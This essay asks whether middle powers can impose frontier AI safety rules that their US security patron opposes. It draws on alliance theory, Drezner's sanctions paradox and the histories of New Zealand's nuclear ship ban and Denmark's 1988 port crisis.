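# Can middle powers set AI safety rules their leading ally opposes?

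## Middle powers, security patrons and the price of disagreement

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models, and the American companies are ahead. Many other governments want a say in how those companies test and release their models, because the models also reach people in their countries. Many of these governments rely on the United States for their defence, so if the US government objects to a rule they want, they have to weigh the rule against the alliance. American allies faced that choice long before AI, over warships, landmines, beef, the sale of sensitive equipment and taxes on internet companies. Those disputes provide much of the evidence on how far an ally can go now.

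A frontier AI safety rule places duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Developers usually have to do some mix of four things: assess whether a model could do severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by resisting shutdown; let outsiders test it; report serious incidents to an authority; and hold back a model that crosses a line set by the rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers such provisions outside the United States and China. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas examined. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Much of what these governments have written is still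 guidance, strategy or draft, which is easier to soften than a statute.

### Who counts as a middle power

A middle power is roughly a state with considerable economic or diplomatic influence that is not a superpower. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a more precise definition. Some define middle powers by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies, or how a country's own diplomats describe it.

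Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. For Schwab and colleagues, an AI middle power has no frontier developer but matters as a market, a regional influence or a rule-maker. Their list therefore includes Kenya and Nigeria, which a wealth test would exclude. France and Canada are borderline cases. Each has a company that trains general-purpose models (Mistral AI and Cohere), but by outside estimates neither company has trained a model using as many as 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's law.

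Sources differ on whether the EU is a middle power. Schwab and colleagues include it among their twenty middle powers. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, groups Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore as middle powers and treats the EU as a separate actor.

A security patron is a stronger state that an ally relies on for protection. In the cases that matter here, it is the United States. Its protection may consist of a treaty promise, troops, intelligence and, for many allies, a nuclear umbrella, meaning a promise to deter attacks on the ally, with American nuclear weapons if necessary. Many middle powers have no such patron and so have less to lose by annoying Washington.

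The EU writes common rules on trade and technology, but the American security guarantee covers most of its member states through NATO, not the EU itself. If the EU adopted a rule Washington opposed, any loss of protection would therefore fall on member states. A member government worried about its borders may press Brussels to relent, though Ireland and Austria, which are outside NATO, have less reason to. In Britain, Japan and South Korea, the same government is responsible for both the rule and the alliance.

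### The bargain in an unequal alliance

Morrow (1991), in *Alliances and Asymmetry*, argues that a superpower and a small country trade different goods when they form an alliance. The weaker state gives up some freedom of action in return for security, and the stronger state provides that security in return for influence over what the weaker one does. This explains such alliances better than the older view that states join them to combine their armies, since a small country's forces hardly change the total. Turney (2017), in *Asymmetric Alliance Treaties*, describes much the same exchange, in which the major power extends the reach of its foreign policy and the minor power gets a guarantee it lacked.

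On this account, a technology restriction that the patron dislikes is an attempt to take back some of the freedom the ally gave up. But nobody wrote down exactly how much it gave up. Defence treaties deal with armed attack. They do not settle whether an ally may keep out nuclear-armed ships, as New Zealand did, let alone whether it may demand safety tests of an American AI company. Much of each dispute is about whether the alliance covers the matter at all.

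Alliances also produce two opposite fears, which Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* treats as a single dilemma. A state may fear abandonment, in which its ally fails to help when needed, or entrapment, in which its ally drags it into a conflict it does not want. Easing one fear tends to sharpen the other, as Peh, Park and Paik (2026) explain, because supporting an ally to keep it close may embolden it, while restraining it may lead it to doubt its partner and leave. For the junior partner, banning the patron's weapons or refusing to join its embargo lowers the risk of entrapment but raises the risk of abandonment.

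The evidence for entrapment is weaker than the fear of it. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which the United States went to war for an ally that its commitment had emboldened. This finding addresses the patron's fear, but not that of a small state that may become a target because it hosts the patron's nuclear weapons.

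An ally that fears abandonment can change its policy without being threatened. The formal model in *Fighting to Be Friends*, a study of how alliances begin, shows why a state that wants a patron's commitment may make concessions to the patron's existing friends, since doing so is evidence that it shares the patron's aims. Australia did this when it accepted Japan's rehabilitation after the Second World War, though it still saw Japan as a danger. A government that quietly drops a technology rule may be sending a similar signal.

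### Why an ally may give way more than an enemy

The best-known argument about pressure between friendly countries comes from the political scientist Daniel Drezner. His book *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) defines economic coercion as disrupting economic exchange, or threatening to, unless the other country meets a stated political demand. The country making the demand is the sender, and the one receiving it is the target.

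The target can concede, or it can refuse and accept a deadlock that costs both sides money. It weighs the immediate losses from each choice, but also the effect on later disputes, because conceding gives the sender leverage and a reputation for winning that it can use again. An adversary expects many more disputes and so guards against this, while an ally expects few and attends mostly to the immediate losses.

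The sender reasons the opposite way. To weaken an adversary, it will accept a deadlock that also hurts itself, but it will threaten an ally only when the ally stands to lose much more than it does. The paradox is therefore that states threaten their adversaries more readily but win more concessions from their allies. Drezner's predictions fit in a four-cell table.

| | Few future conflicts expected (typical of allies) | Many future conflicts expected (typical of adversaries) |
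|---|---|---|
| Deadlock hurts the target far more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Deadlock hurts the target only slightly more | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

Drezner compares South Korea's attempt to acquire nuclear weapons in the mid-1970s with North Korea's in the early 1990s. The United States threatened both countries with economic measures that Drezner estimates would have hurt them about equally. South Korea, which did not see the United States as a threat, conceded, but North Korea would not do so without a reward.

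For wider evidence, Drezner used 116 sanctions cases that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott had compiled. More than 35 percent count as successes on the strictest definition, and fewer than 30 percent as complete failures. That is a better record than most scholars had thought. He also studied Russia's pressure on the fourteen other former Soviet states, where Moscow's formal demands were constant and its allies conceded far more than the others. Robert Pape, another political scientist, argues that the compilers misjudged many of the 116 cases, and Drezner grants that most date from the Cold War.

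A more serious objection is that other researchers have not reliably found the same thing. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) lists two scholars, including Drezner, who found that sanctions work better on allies, two studies that found no such effect, and two that found American sanctions work worse on allies. The last two studies matter most here because the patron is the United States.

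Bapat and colleagues then ran their own test on a newer set of 888 threats and sanctions from 1971 to 2000. They took eighteen factors proposed in earlier work, including alliance, and ran a regression for every possible combination, 262,143 in all, to see which results depended on a researcher's choice of controls. Unlike alliance, two factors held up at every stage, from threat to imposed sanction: severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution.

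Peksen (2019), a political scientist writing for policymakers, still judged sanctions more potent against allies than against hostile states. But the safer reading is that their success depends mostly on the size of the cost they impose, and that friendship helps under conditions nobody has clearly identified.

One of those conditions may be that relations stay friendly. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, re-examined Russia's neighbours in the 2000s and found Russian sanctions much less effective than in the 1990s, and Drezner's model less accurate. They tentatively suggest that the targets had responded to the earlier pressure by finding other customers and energy sources. Drezner acknowledged that a sanctions dispute might change what the two sides expect of each other, but he left this out of his model. If allied governments now expect repeated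 quarrels with Washington, over tariffs one year and AI the next, they belong further to the right in the table, and each has more reason to refuse.

### What a patron can do, and how to count the cost

A patron can pressure an ally with more than trade sanctions. Each tool harms the ally in a different way, and some harms are much easier to quantify than others.

| What the patron can do | What to count | What the count misses |
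|---|---|---|
| Suspend a defence commitment, joint exercises or arms supplies | Length of the suspension; extra defence spending to fill the gap | The worth of a guarantee that nobody has had to use |
| Cut off intelligence | Which channels closed and for how long | Nearly everything, as the details stay secret |
| Impose tariffs | The rate times the value of trade that continues, plus lost exports | American buyers bear part of the bill |
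| Deny technology, such as chips, cloud computing or AI models | Days without access; the price of substitutes; delayed projects | Investment that firms never made because of the risk |
| Refuse visas to officials or campaigners | People named; length of the ban | The effect on colleagues who would like to keep travelling |
| Warn in private | Changes between drafts before and after the warning | Warnings that nobody recorded |

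The US government imposes many of its tariffs under two laws. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets it investigate foreign practices and respond with tariffs, and Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on national security grounds. Governments often have several grievances at once, so a tariff under either law counts as a cost of the disputed rule only if the US government tied it to that rule.

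In AI, newer tools of pressure matter at least as much as older ones. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, considers how the United States might react if middle powers built AI capacity together. It could attach conditions to licences for advanced chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security relationships as leverage or impose Section 232 trade restrictions. Brookings also describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026. In the draft, the department tells countries that have signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent, and private warnings are usually only partly documented, if at all.

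A patron may announce a penalty and never impose it. Congress has passed many laws that impose sanctions automatically, but Drezner points out that almost all of them let the president waive the penalty in the national interest, which makes it easy to spare an ally. He also argues that whether a threat is worth making depends on the gap between the patron's losses and the ally's. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory chips and materials that the American AI industry needs, so cutting them off would also hurt the United States.

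### Two kinds of disagreement

Sometimes an ally restricts something its patron wants left unrestricted, such as a port visit, an import, a transfer of personal data or the release of an AI model. At other times it refuses a restriction its patron wants, usually on selling technology to a rival like the Soviet Union or China.

An ally that restricts something can enforce the rule through its own law and its control over access to its market, so the US government must persuade it to repeal or ignore the rule. The US can more easily bypass an ally that refuses to adopt a restriction. For example, American export controls (the power to forbid or license sales of sensitive goods and knowledge abroad) reach some chipmaking equipment built in other countries with American technology. A foreign company that needs the American market may comply whatever its own government thinks, and Drezner found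 that US sanctions on foreign firms often made them comply for that reason.

A failed attempt to resist American export controls is weak evidence about whether a middle power can set frontier AI safety rules, because those rules restrict something Washington wants left unrestricted. The rules are weak because the model was built outside the middle power's territory and, as Schwab and colleagues put it, the middle power cannot license or tax the company that built it. It can mostly just set terms for its own market.

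### Rules that leave no trace

Any list of disputes between allies leaves out the rules that governments gave up before there was a dispute. Suppose ten allied governments each consider a rule their patron would dislike. Seven drop it in private because they expect trouble, two announce it and withdraw it under threat, and one adopts it and keeps it. The success rate is one in ten, but a historian working from newspapers would find only three cases and calculate a rate of one in three. A reader who knows only the one famous success would conclude that defiance works.

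Research on sanctions has run into the same problem. Morgan and Kobayashi, in *Talking to the Hand*, describe sanctions as bargaining in which each side acts partly on what it expects the other to do. A target that would rather concede than face sanctions has good reason to concede early. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, inferred that most successful coercion should end at the threat, before any sanction takes effect, and found strong support for this in data on economic and regulatory disputes, the kind closest to technology rules. Of the 842 cases that Bapat and colleagues analysed, 332 never went beyond a threat, though not all of those ended in a concession.

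Even a list of threats leaves out governments that gave way without being threatened. Pressure on allies is also less public than pressure on enemies. Washington threatened South Korea privately, and the government in Seoul refused to discuss the matter. Well-known cases of defiance may also give a misleading picture of the consequences, since the governments that went ahead probably expected to be able to bear them.

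A government may drop a proposed rule because its own industry objected, the science was weak or the minister changed jobs, so a missing rule does not prove that it gave in to American pressure. A retreat can be attributed to the United States only if evidence connects the two: a dated warning followed by a changed draft, an official's later account, or a similar country without an American guarantee that went ahead with the same rule. The government's decision must also be compared with what it would have done without pressure, not just with the previous law.

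## New Zealand's ban on nuclear-armed ships

New Zealand is the American ally that has most openly defied Washington by imposing and keeping a restriction on a technology. Since 1984 it has refused entry to warships that carry nuclear weapons or run on nuclear power. The United States responded by withdrawing its promise to defend New Zealand and has not renewed it in the forty years since.

The promise came from the ANZUS treaty, which Australia, New Zealand and the United States signed in San Francisco on 1 September 1951. The anthropologist Hanson (1987) explains in *Trouble in the Family* that New Zealand had relied on the British navy until Japan took Singapore in 1942, and then turned to the strongest friendly power in the Pacific. Under Article IV, each country recognises that an armed attack on any of the three in the Pacific would endanger its own safety, and undertakes to act against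 the common danger. Under Article II, they agree to build up their capacity to resist attack through "self-help and mutual aid". The treaty has no clause on port visits or nuclear weapons, so New Zealand and the United States could disagree in good faith about whether it obliged New Zealand to admit a nuclear-armed ship.

### The break, 1984 to 1987

Labour, led by David Lange, won the July 1984 election on a platform that included making New Zealand a nuclear-free zone. The US secretary of state, George Shultz, was in the region for an ANZUS meeting and met Lange within days. Richard Teare, then second in command at the US embassy in Wellington, recalled in an interview held by ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats, that the American side came away believing Lange would look for a way to keep the ports open. What Lange had said was later disputed.

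For about five months both governments searched for a compromise. Jon Glassman, who ran the State Department's Australia and New Zealand desk, told ADST of a plan, worked out with New Zealand's ambassador, for American ships to return gradually, beginning with ones that clearly carried no nuclear weapons. The navy proposed the USS Buchanan, a conventionally powered destroyer. Lange seemed ready to accept it but changed course after a dispute with his party's members of parliament, and in February 1985 his government refused the visit. According to *United States and New Zealand*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, it refused because the ship could have been carrying nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone thought it was. *The ANZUS Rift* (Short, 1999), a paper by a New Zealand air force officer, quotes an account from the New Zealand side which concedes that the ship "was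 almost certainly not armed with nuclear weapons" but adds that near-certainty was no longer enough.

In March 1985 the United States withdrew from joint exercises and intelligence-sharing arrangements with New Zealand, but it left the security guarantee in place. Late that year Lange's government introduced a bill to write the ban into law, which would make it harder for a later government to reverse. The State Department warned in April 1986 that it would treat such a law as a "material breach" of Article II. Shultz and Lange met in Manila in late June but failed to settle the matter. Shultz said that they parted as friends but that the United States no longer considered itself bound to protect New Zealand.

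The best-supported date for the end of the US security guarantee is 11 August 1986, when Shultz formally announced its suspension in San Francisco. Short quotes a letter from Shultz dated 11 August, and Hanson cites newspaper reports from the following two days. Some sources give 1985, when military cooperation stopped, and ADST gives 17 September 1986. NZCGS's *ANZUS at 70* (2022) gives 1987, which cannot be right because Hanson described the suspension while New Zealand's parliament was still considering the bill.

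Parliament passed the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act in June 1987. By then the United States had imposed its main penalties, so it had little left to threaten New Zealand with.

### Why the two positions could not be squared

The United States would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship or aircraft carried nuclear weapons. James Morton, the embassy's political counsellor, told ADST the military reason for this. Reloading a ship takes a long time, so if the Soviet Union learned that a ship had no nuclear weapons aboard, it would know the ship could not use any for some time.

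The United States would neither confirm nor deny that a ship carried nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Alliances, the NPR, and the Curious Case of New Zealand*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that secrecy was probably not the main purpose of this policy, since the design of American ships made it fairly easy to work out which ones were carrying them. It suggests the policy mattered more as political cover for several allied governments. Their voters disliked nuclear weapons, so the governments preferred not to know for certain what was in their harbours.

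New Zealand's rule depended on whether a ship carried nuclear weapons, which the Americans would not disclose. Under the 1987 Act, the prime minister may approve a foreign warship's visit only if satisfied that it will have no nuclear explosive device aboard. The prime minister can rely on New Zealand officials' advice and does not need a statement from the ship's owner. But American secrecy would still have been compromised, because each approval would have revealed that a ship had no nuclear weapons aboard, and each refusal would have suggested that a ship did.

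Nuclear propulsion caused no such difficulty. The navy said openly which of its ships had reactors, so New Zealand could enforce that half of the ban without asking for information.

Neither side needed the visits much. Pentagon officials told Morton that the navy sent a ship or two a year for the sake of the alliance, and Hanson describes the calls as mainly for rest and recreation. But the Americans would not accept an ally sorting their fleet into acceptable and unacceptable ships. "We have only one navy," said Paul Wolfowitz, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for the region. According to CSIS, New Zealand's leaders had not expected such a forceful reaction and had assumed that Washington would make allowances for an ally's domestic politics. Denmark and Japan also had policies against nuclear weapons in their ports, but they avoided this clash by not asking what visiting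 ships carried, whereas New Zealand's government had promised its voters an answer to that question.

### The thaw

By the mid-1990s, most of the reason for the dispute over weapons was gone. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the removal of nuclear Tomahawk missiles from naval vessels, and in 1994 President Bill Clinton decided that surface ships would no longer be able to launch nuclear weapons. After that, it could be said openly that a visiting destroyer was not nuclear-armed.

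The military freeze continued anyway. When Short arrived at the US Air War College in 1998, the general in command greeted him by asking, "Are we talking to you now?" By then, American forces were holding exercises with former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, but not with New Zealand, which had fought beside them in Korea and Vietnam.

Relations with the United States improved after New Zealand sent troops to Afghanistan and engineers to Iraq. The two countries signed the Wellington Declaration in 2010 and the Washington Declaration in 2012. Later in 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, visited New Zealand, announced that military and intelligence cooperation would resume, and lifted the ban on New Zealand warships at American bases. NAPSNet Policy Forum's *Nuclear-free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* (2012) notes that during the visit the conservative prime minister,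 John Key, ruled out any change to the 1987 Act. In November 2016 the destroyer USS Sampson visited New Zealand with Key's approval under the Act, the first visit by an American warship in more than thirty years.

ADST's summary of the affair wrongly states that the alliance "has been fully restored". RSIS (2010), a Singapore institute for international studies, pointed out that the Wellington Declaration implied no mutual security obligations. The declaration was a framework for practical cooperation in areas such as disaster response. The United States has resumed ship visits and intelligence sharing with New Zealand but has not restored its security guarantee.

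### What New Zealand lost and what it kept

Washington's penalties fell almost entirely on defence and diplomacy, and they lasted for very different lengths of time.

| What New Zealand lost | Known details | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Security guarantee | Suspended by letter, though the treaty has no procedure for suspension | Since August 1986: forty years so far |
| Joint exercises | 22 cancelled by early August 1985; about 6,000 days of individual training lost in 1986 | About 27 years, with partial easing before 2012 |
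| Intelligence | The Americans threatened a complete cut-off; in practice they filtered what they shared | About 27 years at a reduced level |
| Access to senior officials | Washington stopped high-level political and military contact | About four years, 1986 to 1990 |
| Training posts and supplies | Two liaison posts in Hawaii, places at the US Army's staff college, favourable terms for spare parts | Varied; Short was himself at a US college by 1998 |

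The figure for lost training comes from Fisher's *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific* (1986), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Fisher also reports that resignations had cut naval personnel by 23 percent, but he does not show how many sailors left because of the dispute. Short's own experience supports the claim that training was lost. When he returned to flying maritime patrol aircraft in 1987, there were so few exercises that his squadron struggled to stay ready for operations.

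These losses fell on people who had not decided the policy. Before the sanctions took effect, Glassman and a colleague met Lange privately in Los Angeles and read him the list of sanctions. Lange replied that without intelligence reports he would have more time to read the comics in parliament. Meanwhile, officials from his own department, who had spent years on the intelligence exchange, heard the same list in Washington, and one began to sob. Short observes that the penalties did the most harm to the armed forces, the part of the New Zealand state most committed to working with the Americans.

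Voters noticed much less, because trade continued as before. According to Hanson, the United States bought 13 to 15 percent of New Zealand's exports in the 1980s, about as much as Britain, Japan or Australia did. Members of Congress talked of economic sanctions, but the US government imposed none. According to Te Ara, the American share of both New Zealand's imports and exports was higher in 1990, Labour's last year in office, than in 1984, and American investors bought into state companies that Labour was selling, including the telephone company.

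Bapat and colleagues found that severe costs to the target were among the few reliable predictors of whether sanctions work. The United States never imposed severe costs on New Zealand's economy, which helps explain why its pressure failed. A threat to lamb and butter exports would have put much more pressure on Lange's government. The case therefore gives little guidance on how well an ally would withstand tariffs.

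New Zealand also kept its alliance with Australia. Australia continued to meet separately with New Zealand's defence ministers, so ANZUS became two bilateral relationships, one between Australia and the United States and one between Australia and New Zealand. *New Zealand paying for nuclear ban*, a 1987 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that defence ties between Australia and New Zealand had improved. Those ties are still growing. In September 2026 the two navies signed "Plan Tasman", which *New Zealand, Australia sign pact to deepen naval cooperation* (Lee-Frampton, 2026) describes as a blueprint for integrating them.

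### Making an example of a small ally

The United States punished New Zealand mainly to stop other allies from copying it, as the American officials who designed the penalties have said. Glassman told ADST that his superiors wanted the sanctions spelled out clearly, more as a lesson for Europe and Japan than because of New Zealand. Morton, who agreed with the policy, recalled that Pentagon officials spoke of "the New Zealand disease" and feared it would spread to Norway or Denmark.

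In the 1980s, both critics and supporters of the ban discussed the possibility that it would spread. Fisher urged Washington to show that such policies "will not work in New Zealand". Hanson said the idea might catch on in Japan, whose peace movement might demand that the government enforce its own ban; in the Philippines, where the leases on two large American bases were due for renegotiation; and in Britain, where opposition leader Neil Kinnock had endorsed New Zealand's position.

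Australia's Labor government also wanted New Zealand punished. According to Glassman, it pushed Washington "very hard" because it feared that the idea of a ban would spread within its own party. It had some reason to worry, since Fisher reports that the party's left wing had won 40 percent of delegates' votes at its 1984 national conference. Kim Beazley, a long-serving Australian defence minister of the period, later said that the Americans "were worried about us" and even more worried about Japan, and that cutting military ties with New Zealand was enough to show both countries that a ban would be unwise.

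No other American treaty ally later passed a law like New Zealand's. The *Bulletin* article described the policy in 1987 as a model for other countries, but noted that the New Zealand government was generally unwilling to promote it abroad. Lange often said that the policy was not for export, although Fisher reports that he tried to interest the Philippine president, Corazon Aquino, in it. In 1985, fifteen Pacific states, including New Zealand and Australia, agreed on a regional treaty against nuclear weapons, but it let each state decide for itself whether to allow port visits.

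It is harder to show that the punishment was why other allies held back. Beazley's testimony is the best evidence that the punishment worked, but he belonged to a government that had asked for it. Allies also had other reasons. They could satisfy voters more easily by not asking whether visiting ships carried nuclear weapons, Kinnock lost the British election of 1987, and the removal of nuclear weapons from American ships in the 1990s left little to ban. Fear that other allies would copy New Zealand does explain why Washington spent so much effort on a country whose ports it hardly used. The same fear might lead Washington to react strongly to a small ally's AI law, even if the law had little direct effect on American companies.

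### The American case

The United States complained that New Zealand had stopped doing its share. The Western allies had jointly taken on containing the Soviet Union, and the Americans saw hosting the ships that did this as part of New Zealand's contribution. Shultz accused New Zealand of having "walked off the job", and Senator William Cohen said that it "cannot be a part-time member of the alliance". Teare argued from the treaty that the United States had promised to defend New Zealand and might need everything in its arsenal to do so.

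Lange answered that ANZUS had never been a nuclear alliance and that New Zealand did not want nuclear weapons used in its defence. He said a country that claimed their protection was "asking for trouble", since it gave an enemy a reason to target that country. This was a form of the fear of entrapment. Fisher replied that the New Zealand leaders who signed the treaty had supported American and British nuclear tests in the South Pacific, and that the ANZUS council had declared in 1963 that making the region nuclear-free would upset the strategic balance. He was right about the history, but a council statement from 1963 does not bind a government elected in 1984, and the treaty's text does not mention nuclear weapons.

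The charge that New Zealand shirked its duty is weak if it concerns New Zealand alone. The country kept a battalion in Singapore, and banning one or two ship visits a year did not reduce American strength in the Pacific. The charge is stronger if every ally had done the same. If Japan, Norway and the Philippines had all demanded to know what each ship carried, the US Navy could not have operated as it did. So the charge, like the decision to punish New Zealand, depended on the worry that other allies would copy it.

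### Why New Zealand did it

Political scientist Amy Catalinac examined New Zealand's motive in a 2010 article in *Foreign Policy Analysis*. Pearls and Irritations reprints her summary in *How and why New Zealand withdrew or was forced from ANZUS*. She treated the dispute as a case of a small state opposing its stronger ally within the alliance, and drew four possible explanations from earlier research on alliances. She then interviewed 22 people involved in the dispute and analysed the content of New Zealand's parliamentary debates from 1976 to 1984.

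She concluded that the main motive was a desire for more autonomy in foreign policy. The interviews and the parliamentary debates complement each other. People interviewed two decades later may describe their motives as nobler or tidier than they were, but the debates took place before the break, when nobody knew the outcome.

The result fits Morrow's account of unequal alliances as an exchange of freedom for security. If New Zealand's leaders wanted some of that freedom back, threatening to end the alliance was a poor way to stop them, because ending it would give them more freedom. But in one 1985 poll, 75 percent of New Zealanders supported the ban on nuclear weapons, and in another later that year, more than 70 percent wanted to stay in ANZUS. Lange insisted that he had never meant to break the alliance. Catalinac's explanation therefore works better for the politicians and activists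 who drove the policy than for the public, which seems to have hoped to avoid choosing between the ban and the alliance.

### How much depended on distance

New Zealand lies far from any likely attacker, and in the mid-1980s few New Zealanders felt threatened. Hanson found that even mainstream conservatives, who opposed the ban, did not seriously expect an invasion. The International Churchill Society (2015) notes that the end of the American guarantee "caused little public stir", since the country's one real security worry, instability in Southeast Asia, had faded. Fisher warned of Soviet ships and bombers in Vietnam and a Soviet fishing deal with the island state of Kiribati, but both places were far from Auckland.

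Distance doesn't fully explain the ban, because Australia was also remote and kept its ports open to American ships. A 1986 review for the Australian government found no "conceivable prospect" of an invasion. But Australia had more to lose than New Zealand, including special access to American intelligence in return for hosting satellite and communications stations, and its prime minister, Bob Hawke, was firmly pro-American. New Zealand could do without the American guarantee because it faced little danger, and it adopted the ban because voters elected a party that cared more about the ban than about the guarantee.

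The United States also gave up almost nothing when it punished New Zealand by ending military cooperation, because it had no bases there and limited trade. Many of the middle powers now considering AI rules, such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, are closer to a hostile power and would miss American protection far more than New Zealand did. But the United States would also lose more by breaking with them, because of their place in the AI supply chain.

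### The ban in 2026

The 1987 Act is still in force, and debate about it has shifted from nuclear weapons to nuclear propulsion. In May 2026 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, accused New Zealand of "freeloading" on the American military. His complaint was about low defence spending, not nuclear ships (1News, *Pete Hegseth says NZ is 'freeloading' off American military*, 2026). New Zealand's defence minister, Chris Penk, then suggested it would be helpful to discuss the difference between nuclear weapons and nuclear propulsion. Opposition parties quickly asked whether the government was planning a review (Gillespie, *Why a US 'freeloading' claim has put the heat on NZ's independent foreign policy*, 2026). The prime minister, Christopher Luxon, told Newstalk ZB (2026) that the policy "isn't changing while I'm prime minister".

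American pressure over the ban is now mild. The new US ambassador, Jared Novelly, said in July that he would love to see nuclear ships in New Zealand waters, but that it was not for him to change the country's laws and he had seen no appetite for a change, according to the Otago Daily Times' *US ambassador targets nuclear-free policy* (2026). New Zealand's foreign minister, Winston Peters, was more critical. Oliver's *Not without costs* (2026) reports a September speech in which he granted that the ban had strengthened national identity but called its effect on the country's freedom of action "far more mixed" because it had brought costs, which he did not specify.

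Distance may also protect New Zealand less than it used to. In July 2026 Chinese state media released footage of a nuclear-powered submarine launching a strategic missile. The Taiwanese outlet udn Global argued in *從「白吃白喝」到巨浪飛彈來襲* (2026) that such missiles could reach New Zealand from waters close to China, and asked whether the nuclear-free policy had reached its end. An American security guarantee would matter more against that threat than it did against the Soviet fleet of the 1980s, but a ban on port visits neither increases nor reduces the threat.

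Luxon's future is uncertain. The November 2026 election left his bloc with 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to the Associated Press' *Deadlocked final result in New Zealand's election leaves a centrist newcomer* (2026). By the end of that month, he was a caretaker prime minister negotiating with a small centrist party.

Whoever governs will face the problem that Australia, New Zealand's only formal ally, plans to operate nuclear-powered submarines. The *Otago Daily Times* editorial *The percentage debate* explained that this was Penk's underlying point. The Act would keep the submarines out of New Zealand's ports just as the two navies are working to integrate.

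## Denmark and Japan: nuclear bans enforced by not asking

Denmark and Japan also barred nuclear weapons from their ports, and both kept their American security guarantees. Neither government checked visiting ships, though officials in both knew that some carried nuclear weapons, and for decades both governments let their citizens believe that the bans worked.

### Denmark's ban and the footnotes

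Denmark has refused since 1957 to have nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime. From 1976, foreign warships needed permission, requested through diplomatic channels, to dock in Denmark or pass through its waters, according to Deseret News' *Denmark says NATO ships with N weapons can dock*. Denmark did not ask what the ships carried and took the position that allies would obey the ban. In the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Uneasy Over Danish Bid to Bolster Ban on Visiting A-Armed Ships*, a Danish official at NATO said that allied warships had in some cases brought nuclear arms into port, "but we closed one eye". Norway and Spain, which also kept nuclear weapons off their soil in peacetime, did not ask visiting ships either.

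In the 1980s the Danish parliament became less willing to leave the matter alone. Poul Schlüter, the Conservative prime minister, led a minority government, and the Social Democrats, the Radical Liberals and smaller left-wing parties could outvote him on foreign policy. Aarhus University's *Foreign policy* counts 23 security motions they passed between 1982 and 1988. The motions obliged ministers to record Danish reservations, mainly about nuclear weapons, as footnotes to NATO's texts. Sauerberg (1988), in *The General Election in Denmark 1988*, notes that no Danish government had ever survived so many defeats without resigning. The footnotes embarrassed Schlüter's ministers but placed no restrictions on the American navy.

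### The crisis of April 1988

On 14 April 1988 the same majority passed a resolution that did affect the navy. In it, parliament stated that for thirty years Denmark had not accepted nuclear arms on its territory, including its ports, and urged the government to tell visiting warships so, though the ships did not have to reply.

Britain and the United States objected anyway. In *House of Commons PQs* on 19 April, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, called the resolution "very similar to a New Zealand one" and said it meant that British ships could not visit Denmark or practise reinforcing it. She was wrong about the similarity but had a point about the effect. Neither navy would confirm or deny whether any of its ships carried nuclear weapons, but a captain who entered a port after being told it was closed to them would in effect be declaring that he had none.

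Shultz, still the US secretary of state, called the policy a "real problem" and told the Danish foreign minister that he did not like it "one bit". But he refused to say what NATO would do if Denmark went ahead, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Shultz Cautions Danes on Nuclear Ban*. An American official at NATO warned that allies might be unable to reinforce Denmark in a crisis before war broke out. This was a more serious threat than any New Zealand faced, since Denmark guarded the Soviet fleet's way out of the Baltic and relied on British and American troops arriving in time.

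Schlüter called an election for 10 May. Sauerberg gives several reasons, most of them domestic. Schlüter was tired of losing votes, and he accused the Social Democratic leader, Svend Auken, of breaking a promise to support a milder text. Defence was also a favourable issue for him, because a Gallup poll in March had found 59 percent of Danes in favour of NATO membership and 16 percent against. Foreign newspapers treated the election as a referendum on the New Zealand model, and British statements encouraged that view. The White House seemed less concerned, and its spokesman joked that to him "Danish" was breakfast. An official apology followed that night.

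Only 11 percent of voters named NATO as important to their choice. The right-wing Progress Party gained the most, rising from 4.8 to 9.0 percent, and the result left no clear majority for or against a tighter ban, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *NATO Issue Unresolved by Divided Vote in Denmark*. The balance changed in the negotiations afterwards, when the Radical Liberals joined Schlüter's government in June and the opposition lost the votes it needed to defeat him.

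The new government then left the resolution standing but did not carry it out. It sent the embassies of the NATO countries concerned a note about Danish policy that did not mention nuclear weapons, and it sent nothing to their ships. On 20 June a British minister told parliament that Royal Navy visits would continue under the old procedures (Hansard, 1988). In July the destroyer USS Conyngham called at Aalborg. It was a sister ship of the USS Buchanan, which New Zealand had turned away in 1985, and it carried launchers for a rocket that could take a nuclear warhead, according to *USS Conyngham Visit to Aalborg, Denmark, July 1988*.

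It is hard to credit the allies' warnings with this outcome. Before the April vote, Schlüter's government had already proposed informing governments instead of ships, which is close to what it did in June. The Radical Liberals had also signalled that they wanted to stop voting with the left. Schlüter campaigned on the warnings to get something he already wanted.

### Greenland

Denmark's ban was weakest in Greenland, where the United States had bases under a 1951 defence agreement. In November 1957 the American ambassador asked Prime Minister H. C. Hansen whether he wished to know before the United States stored nuclear weapons at its base at Thule. American officials thought the agreement already allowed them to store weapons there, but the ambassador felt a moral obligation to be open.

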